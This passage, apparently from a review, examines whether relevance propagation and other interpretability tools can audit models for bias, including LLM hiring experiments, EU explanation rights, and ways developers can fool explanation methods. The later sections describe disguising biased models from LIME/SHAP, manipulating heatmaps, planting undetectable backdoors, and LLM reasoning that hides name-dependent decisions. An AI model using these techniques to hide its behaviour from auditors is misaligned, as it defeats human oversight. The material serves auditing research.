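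Researchers have applied LRP more often to models that predict a protected attribute than to models whose decisions might depend on one. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) trained four network designs on Adience, a set of 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people. The best network labelled gender correctly 92.6% of the time. LRP heatmaps showed that the networks recognised women mainly by the hairline and eyes and men by the lower half of the face. A network that started from random weights relied on isolated features, such as eyebrows and lips for women and uncovered ears for men, while one already trained on other photographs used more of the face.

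The first network might therefore misclassify men whose ears are covered. The study shows what the networks relied on, but not whether they were less accurate for some groups than for others, because it doesn't report error rates by group.

Achtibat and colleagues came closer to finding an unfair rule when they applied their concept-by-concept version of LRP to a classifier that detects female faces. In one photograph, the negative relevance was concentrated around the collar. They traced it to two channels in a hidden layer that respond to the collars of shirts and suits, so the network had learned to treat formal clothing as evidence that a person isn't a woman. The classifier also labelled a long-haired man as female because of his hair.

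Tracing relevance through hidden units was an advantage here because a heatmap alone would have marked the collar in one picture, while the channels' other example images showed that the network had learned a general rule about collars. An auditor who could only query the network could have tested that rule by adding collars to photographs or removing them, but only after thinking to check collars.

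In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025), Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues tried to measure how far a diagnosis relies on sex or race. They first confirmed that networks could identify a person's sex and race from brain scans. They then used Grad-CAM, a related method that also needs access to a network's internals, on networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in such scans.

1. Train one network on data where the balance of sexes (or races) is similar in the training and test sets, and another on skewed data, where the disease mostly goes with one group in training and with the other in testing.
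2. Train a third network to predict the protected attribute itself.
3. Compute a heatmap for each scan, rank the regions of the brain by their average score, and average the ranks over all patients.
4. Subtract the balanced network's ranks from those of the other two networks, and correlate the two sets of differences.

If a network trained on skewed data relies more on regions that reveal sex, the correlation should be high. In the two experiments on sex, it was 0.85 and 0.59 with a ResNet-50, and 0.66 and 0.67 with a transformer. For race, it was 0.32 and 0.08. Performance also fell when the researchers trained on skewed data, clearly for sex and less clearly for race, where there were few Black patients.

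The correlations look stronger than they are. Both sets of differences subtract the same ranks, which makes them correlate even if the networks have nothing in common. Three unrelated lists with equal spread would give a correlation of about 0.5. Achara and colleagues checked for this with a permutation test, and only three of the six results remained significant. One of the three was the race result with a correlation of 0.08, which is hard to interpret. The evidence is fairly good for the first experiment on sex, where both networks passed the test, and weak for the rest.

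### Where bias sits in a language model

In text, researchers usually find a bias in the outputs first and then look at internals to explain it. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) put different first names into 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, half about women and half about men. Llama 3.1 8B identified the occupation correctly more often when the name matched the stereotype, as with a woman's name in a dietitian's biography. The researchers then examined how the model represents gender internally to find a possible explanation.

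*Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models* (2021) tries to find which components of BERT introduce gender bias. The researchers swapped the genders in sentences about occupations and compared the strength of the attention between the pronoun and the occupation. They found that the matrices that produce queries and keys introduced much more bias than the other modules, including the one that turns words into vectors.

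If that is right, a developer knows where to start on a repair. But a bias inside the model may not show up in its decisions. Balkır and colleagues cite a study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others that found no correlation between measures of bias in word vectors and measures of bias in the tasks that used them. An auditor who finds a biased component has to check its effect on the output before concluding anything about fairness.

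### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

The most thorough experiment on a practical decision uses internal analysis without relevance scores. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates. They used real CVs from the IT sector and changed only the names, so that each suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between otherwise identical CVs.

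With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, four open models showed differences of about 2% or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With text from Meta's careers page, the difference for Mistral Small rose from 2% to 11%, although the warnings were the same. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial differences of 6 to 9%. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates.

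Comparing the models' decisions exposed a bias that their written reasoning did not reveal. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for any mention of race or gender and found none, even for 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name.

Their repair works on activations.

1. Run the model on separate, artificial texts about people of each race, and average the activations at every layer for each group.
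2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u that goes with race.
3. Calculate b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a CV, move every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They do the same for gender. If the two groups' activations average 1 and 3 along u, every activation is moved to 2 along u, and its components at right angles to u stay the same. The formula has the same form as the earlier repair for shortcuts in image networks, with a neutral midpoint as the target.

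The edit brought the differences below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only slightly for three of the four models.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

We learn most about what internals can add from an experiment with proxies. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and instead made each candidate a member of an alumni network, either at historically Black Howard or Morehouse or at mostly White Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college name also conveys things like prestige and location, so this result alone doesn't show that the models had inferred race. But Karvonen and Marks had built the edit from texts that signalled race openly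 and had nothing to do with these colleges, and it still removed most of the difference.

An auditor limited to queries would struggle to get the same evidence. They could add more colleges and try to match them for prestige and region, but they could never match them on everything. The edit isn't conclusive either, because the direction u may also represent other features that were correlated with race in the artificial texts, but it does test a specific explanation of the bias by intervening on the model.

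Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they studied only two races and two genders, and that most of their prompts contained no detailed job description. They also mention that Nguyen and Tan, who had earlier erased race from two smaller models, reduced bias by only about half and found that the edit carried over poorly to other prompts. The bias was detected entirely from inputs and outputs, though the internals helped to explain and remove it.

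### Missing comparisons with queries

A fair test of relevance propagation would give two auditors the same model with a known bias, let one use LRP and restrict the other to queries, and count what each finds. None of these studies did that, and such comparisons seem rare. Balkır and colleagues listed seven studies that had applied explanation methods to bias in text models, six of them on hate speech detection. The studies used SHAP, LIME, altered inputs or attention weights, but not relevance propagation. Some only illustrated a bias with a few examples. One applied SHAP to two inputs to show the political bias of a hate speech model.

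Comparisons on other tasks suggest that LRP would add little to input-output tests of a lender's model with few inputs, unless those inputs cancel out or substitute for one another. It would probably add more for images. But the clearest gains in fairness checks came from probes and edits, which use the internals differently than LRP does.

### Low relevance and fair treatment

A low score for sex does not prove that a model is fair. Deck and colleagues found claims in the literature that it does, and rejected them because low importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes.

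Suppose a lender's model subtracts three points for part-time work and gives no weight to the applicant's sex. If 60% of the women and 10% of the men work part-time, women score 1.5 points lower on average. Every explanation method that follows the weights will still give sex a relevance of zero. Now suppose the lender adds 1.5 points to every woman's score. The average scores are then equal, but sex is relevant to every woman's result.

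Such a correction can be reasonable. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests. If richer applicants can pay for coaching and take the test again, the same score means different things in different groups, and a model that has access to group membership can adjust for this. A check that treats any use of a protected attribute as unfair would count this adjustment against the model.

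LRP can also mislead an auditor. A lender's model might give men two extra points, with sex coded as 1 for men and 0 for women. LRP-0 multiplies by the input, so sex gets zero relevance when it explains any woman's refusal. Coding women as 1 and men as 0, with a weight of −2 and a suitable constant, produces the same scores, but LRP-0 then gives sex a relevance of −2 for women. The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions and would still give zero. An auditor who doesn't know the coding and the rule can't tell what a zero means, and a lender who wants to look good could choose both.

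El-Sharif, summarising a paper written with Vale and Ali, concludes that explanations added after training can't show that a model doesn't discriminate. One reason is that many such methods build a simpler model that only approximates the original. LRP works on the original weights, so this reason applies less to it. But El-Sharif also points out that these methods aren't designed to show whether groups get equal outcomes, which is equally true of LRP. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) likewise holds that explanations based on black-box access can't reliably certify a model as fair.

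### One case at a time

Even if an explanation clearly shows bias in one refusal, it can't show how many other cases that bias affects. Balkır and colleagues point out that the user has to choose which cases to explain, and so has to suspect a particular bias beforehand.

Conservation suggests a partial answer. If each applicant's relevance scores sum to the output, the difference between two groups' average outputs is

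Σ_i (average R_i in group 0 − average R_i in group 1)

In the part-time example, the average relevance of part-time work is −1.8 for women and −0.3 for men, which accounts for the whole gap of 1.5. The same calculation works for hidden units, so it could help locate where in the network a gap arises. But the result depends on an arbitrary choice of propagation rule, since two rules that both conserve relevance can divide the gap differently. Shapley values also sum to a fixed total, so someone who can only query the model can do the same calculation for the inputs.

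Images must be aligned before their explanations can be averaged. Achara and colleagues couldn't find a consistent pattern by looking at the explanation maps, so they aligned every scan to a standard brain atlas. *FaceX* (2024) describes summary explanations for face classifiers. When its developers trained a gender classifier on data in which race was correlated with gender, the summary highlighted the skin regions. They had introduced this bias deliberately, so the result shows that the method can confirm a known flaw.

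The explanations themselves may be better for some people than for others. In *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023) applied two explanation tools to systems that detect attempts to fool face recognition, and found that the quality of the explanations differed clearly between men and women. An audit that relies on such tools could miss more problems in the group with the worse explanations.

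People also have to recognise a bias when they see it. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a hate speech detector that flags insults a minority has reclaimed. If a heatmap highlighted the insult, anyone unfamiliar with that usage would think the flag was justified. Some disparities have no visible source in the input. Certain privacy protections, for instance, reduce a model's accuracy more for groups with little training data, and highlighting words in a sentence won't reveal that.

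Sensible explanations are not a reliable sign that a model is fair. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained language models on biographies and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Some of their training methods were meant to improve fairness, and others to make the models rely on the passages people consider relevant. They describe the two qualities as "orthogonal", so improving one did not guarantee improving the other.

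### Whether a dependence is justified

Even if an auditor proves that a model marks people down for part-time work and that this is why women score lower, someone still has to decide whether the model should be allowed to do so. Balkır and colleagues argue that many unwanted correlations, such as those between gender and occupation, accurately describe an unequal world and are not errors in the data. A model that reproduces them can therefore be working as intended.

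The answer can also depend on where the model is used. Kirat and colleagues report that US courts have refused to apply the doctrine of disparate impact to part-time work, while the European Court of Justice has protected part-time workers, most of whom are women. An employer could use the same model in both places, with the same relevance scores, and have a much stronger legal case in the US than in the EU.

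## Who can run such a check, and can its result be faked?

Relevance scores, probes and edits all require access to a network's weights, which companies usually keep secret. Someone refused credit can ask for an explanation, and a regulator may be able to demand more. Either could still be misled if the developer has made the model look better under examination than it is in use.

### Explaining a model without its weights

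In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2017) brought the 1995 distinction between decompositional and pedagogical methods into the legal debate about a right to explanation. They cited deep Taylor decomposition as a decompositional method but saw more promise in pedagogical methods, which obtain information about a model by querying it.

Their reasons were partly legal. Under European data protection law, a person's right of access shouldn't harm trade secrets, and companies can use this to resist disclosure. A pedagogical explanation needs far less access, so it is less likely to face that objection. If a company lets customers query its model over the internet, outsiders might be able to build explanations without its approval. Explanations of individual cases also wouldn't reveal enough to rebuild the whole model. Edwards and Veale's follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018),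 described explanations of this kind as a possible "middle ground" on trade secrets.

They also noted that a simple model fitted to a complex one captures the main pattern but drops the unusual cases. Yet people with unusual records may be the most likely to get a surprising decision and ask why. They knew of no research on whether this happens.

The legal use of the terms soon became less clear. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Deeks divided explanations into "exogenous" ones, which describe a model from outside, and "decompositional" ones, which are meant to explain or replicate its reasoning. Deeks put surrogate models in the decompositional group, such as a decision tree that imitates a model for predicting diabetes risk. But Deeks also noted that a surrogate is built without access to the original model's weights. That makes it pedagogical under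 the 1995 classification, like TREPAN.

A court that ordered a "decompositional" explanation in this sense might receive a decision tree from someone who had never looked inside the network. An order that specified the type of access required, such as access to weights, activations or queries, would avoid the ambiguity.

### The case for inside access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which allows only queries. White-box access includes the weights, activations and gradients, and "outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

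With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, study its components separately, and train it further to see what it is capable of. Casper and colleagues also think black-box explanations are often unreliable. Much of their case concerns harmful behaviour in large general-purpose models, where the possible inputs are endless, so it is weaker for a lender's model with 30 inputs.

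An auditor can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model. The auditor could work on the developer's premises, or send instructions to a server that runs the computations and returns only the results. A server would suit relevance propagation, because it could run the forward and backward passes and return the relevance of any layer without releasing the weights. The auditor would then have to trust that the server was running the right model and returning its actual results.

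Courts have similar options. Deeks mentions that a judge could examine an algorithm in private or have independent experts review it under a nondisclosure agreement.

### What European law provides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions a computer makes about them without human involvement. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria in 2025.

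A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and refused to explain further. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that CK should get the formula, the value it gave to each of her details, and the ranges within which different details would have received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check what she had been told.

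In its judgment, available on BAILII, the Court confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which the agency could produce with queries alone.

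CK also had reason to doubt what the agency told her. According to the Vienna court, the information she received showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had led to her being refused. The Court of Justice held that an explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied" and that the agency had to explain any such discrepancy. But it did not adopt the expert's list, so CK may still have no way to verify the explanation herself. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from the right altogether.

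The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds another right. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that seriously affect a person and involve most of the "high-risk" uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act, but only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The organisation using the system must give the explanation, but a bank that bought its model from another company might not have the weights to share.

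Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, published on EUR-Lex that July, did not change Article 86 or its date, but it postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so it probably has little effect until that category applies. Even then, the Act will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

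Neither Article 15 nor Article 86 requires an explanation to use a model's internals or entitles the person affected to see them. French law comes closer for decisions by public bodies. Edwards and Veale describe a 2017 decree that entitles people to the parameters applied to their case and, where appropriate, how those parameters were weighted. That could mean the weight and value of each input to a linear score, but a list of a deep network's weights would tell the recipient almost nothing.

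Regulators can get more information under the AI Act. The text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess the system and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient, according to the text from another firm, Mishcon de Reya.

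The clearest provision on weights is in the European Commission's *Annex 7*. It allows notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain products before sale, to obtain the trained model and its relevant parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have failed. A credit scoring model is unlikely to reach that stage, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems on the list used to designate these bodies.

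The amending law also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act. The Office can order access and explanations and appoint outside auditors for certain systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The law thus treats access to the weights mostly as a last resort, whereas Casper and colleagues would make it a normal part of a rigorous audit.

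### Models that behave differently under test

LIME and SHAP explain a model using its outputs for made-up inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person. For example, if LIME varies age and years of employment separately, it may create a record of a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how to hide a biased rule from explanation methods that test a model on made-up records. The system combined a rule that used only race or sex, a harmless rule that ignored both, and a component trained to tell real records from made-up ones. Real people got the biased rule's decision, while the explanation method mostly received the harmless rule's answers. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly reduced emissions when it detected an official test.

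"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tested the disguise on data about criminal reoffending, local crime rates and credit. LIME and SHAP ranked the protected attribute as the most important input when the model was not disguised, but usually ranked a harmless input first when it was. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP, which tends to spread importance over several inputs.

The trick hides the bias from the explanation, but the model's decisions are still biased. An auditor who ran real applicants' records through the model and compared approval rates would see the difference between groups. Changing only the race or sex on a real record would often reveal the bias too, if the altered record still looked realistic. LRP isn't vulnerable to this trick in the same way, because it doesn't need made-up inputs.

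One defence for LIME and SHAP is to generate more realistic inputs. Another, proposed in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023), is to check whether a model answers made-up inputs differently from similar real ones, and leave the suspicious answers out of the explanation. This needs only queries to the model and a set of real records.

A developer can also manipulate the data instead of the model. SHAP compares each person with a background sample, which the developer may supply. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues chose samples that made a protected attribute look less important but still passed statistical tests for being representative. The attribute's score fell by up to 90%. Access to the weights wouldn't have exposed this, but an auditor with access to the full data could have drawn a fresh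 sample instead of relying on the developer's.

Surrogate models offer another way to fake an explanation. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues searched for simple models that agreed closely with an unfair one but treated groups more equally. A company could publish such a model as the explanation of its unfair one. The two models must disagree on some people, so an auditor should look at who those people are.

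If the company writes the explanation itself, it can lie. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for a discriminatory reason and blames their clothes. They show that a single explanation can't expose the lie. Comparing it with another case can reveal a contradiction, for example if someone else got in wearing the same clothes, but finding such a pair may take a great many queries. An individual like CK, who sees only her own case, would have difficulty finding one.

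### Altering explanations that use the internals

Explanations computed from a network's internals can also be manipulated, and people with close ties to LRP produced some of the evidence. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made barely visible changes to photographs that hardly affected the network's output but made the heatmaps match an unrelated picture of their choice. This worked on several explanation methods, including LRP.

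"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" traced the problem to curvature, meaning sharp changes in the gradient like those in gradient shattering. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus units when computing the explanation smoothed the gradient and made the heatmaps harder to manipulate. This kind of deception also requires altering each input, so an auditor can rule it out by supplying the photographs.

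Retraining the model affects the heatmaps for every input at once. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) continued training standard image networks with an added loss term that rewarded misleading heatmaps. The networks lost little accuracy, but their heatmaps became misleading under LRP, Grad-CAM and other methods. The effect carried over to new images, and often to explanation methods the researchers hadn't targeted, so comparing two kinds of heatmap isn't a reliable defence.

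Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* why explanations can be manipulated so much. Real data cover only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A developer can change what the network computes outside that part without affecting any decision on real data. This can still change the gradient, which depends partly on how the output varies in directions leading away from the data.

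Suppose a lender records each applicant's sex as x1 (1 for men, 0 for women), and a second field, x2, always has the same value. These three formulas give every real applicant the same score:

| Formula | Gradient for x1 and x2 | Gradient along directions found in real data |
|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2·x2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| −3·x1 + 5·x2 | (−3, 5) | (1, 1) |

All three formulas give men two extra points. But a gradient-based explanation would make being male look like an advantage under the first formula, irrelevant under the second and a disadvantage under the third. Changing x1 alone would be just as misleading, because no real applicant has different values for x1 and x2.

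As a defence, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along directions in which real data vary. The last column shows the result. Here, x1 and x2 always change together, so the three formulas get the same explanation. For photographs, the auditor has to estimate these directions from examples, and so needs representative data as well as the weights.

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) dealt with fairness more directly in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*. They trained existing models further with a penalty on the gradient with respect to a protected attribute. Several explanation methods then ranked the attribute as unimportant, although the models' accuracy barely changed and their outcomes for different groups generally hadn't become fairer.

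A small invented network shows how the gradient can vanish while the bias remains. Let s be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let part of the lender's score be

max(0, 4s − 1) − max(0, 4s − 3)

For women this is 0, and for men it is 3 − 1 = 2. The slope is zero in both cases, because both units are off at s = 0 and their slopes of 4 and −4 cancel at s = 1. Gradient × input therefore gives sex a score of zero for everyone. LRP-0 does the same if the biases are included in the denominator, but if they are left out, it gives sex the correct score of 2 for men. An auditor could also change s from 1 to 0 in one query and see the two points disappear.

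### What an auditor with the weights can detect

These deceptions require different things of a dishonest developer, and the weights help to expose only some of them.

| Deception | What the developer must do | What can expose it | Do the weights help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to made-up inputs | Build a model that detects them | Decisions on real records | Yes, but queries may be enough |
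| Biased background sample | Control the data behind the explanation | A sample the auditor draws | No |
| Flattering surrogate | Search for a suitable simple model | Cases where it disagrees with the original | Little |
| Invisible changes to inputs | Alter every input under examination | Inputs the auditor supplies | Yes, for smoothing the explanation |
| Retraining to change heatmaps | Retrain with the explanation method in mind | Realistic changes to inputs, or interventions on hidden units | Yes, together with representative data |

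Access to a model's internals doesn't make an explanation trustworthy, and retraining a model to produce misleading LRP explanations may be no harder than building one that produces misleading LIME explanations. But an auditor with the weights can try tests the developer didn't prepare for. A developer who retrains a model to produce heatmaps that hide its bias has to leave its decisions nearly unchanged, so the bias must still pass through the network. Switching off hidden units or overwriting their activations may show where.

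Such a check may not find everything. A developer can hide a rule in a model that changes its decision when someone makes a slight, secret alteration to the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can add such a rule to any model so that no practical number of queries will reveal it. For certain simple types of network, they proved that even an auditor with the weights and the training data couldn't find it.

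This seriously limits audits that look for any possible misbehaviour, but it limits fairness checks less. A secret rule could let a few chosen applicants through unnoticed, but a rule that disadvantaged women in general would have to be triggered by many women's ordinary records, and its effect would show up in the approval rates.

An auditor also needs to know that the model being examined is the one making the decisions. The auditor can send the same inputs to the examined model and the one in use, then compare the results, but a company that could identify the auditor's queries might answer them with the examined model. Decisions that customers have already received are harder to fake, and the auditor can rerun those cases on the examined model to see whether the results match.

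Cryptography may eventually make such checks possible without revealing the weights. *ExpProof* (2025), by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it. The company first commits to a model, then proves that it used that model and computed a LIME explanation correctly. This proof would stop the company from inventing an explanation or swapping models between the decision and the explanation. It wouldn't stop the deception that Slack and colleagues demonstrated, because LIME gives a misleading explanation of their biased model even when it is computed correctly.
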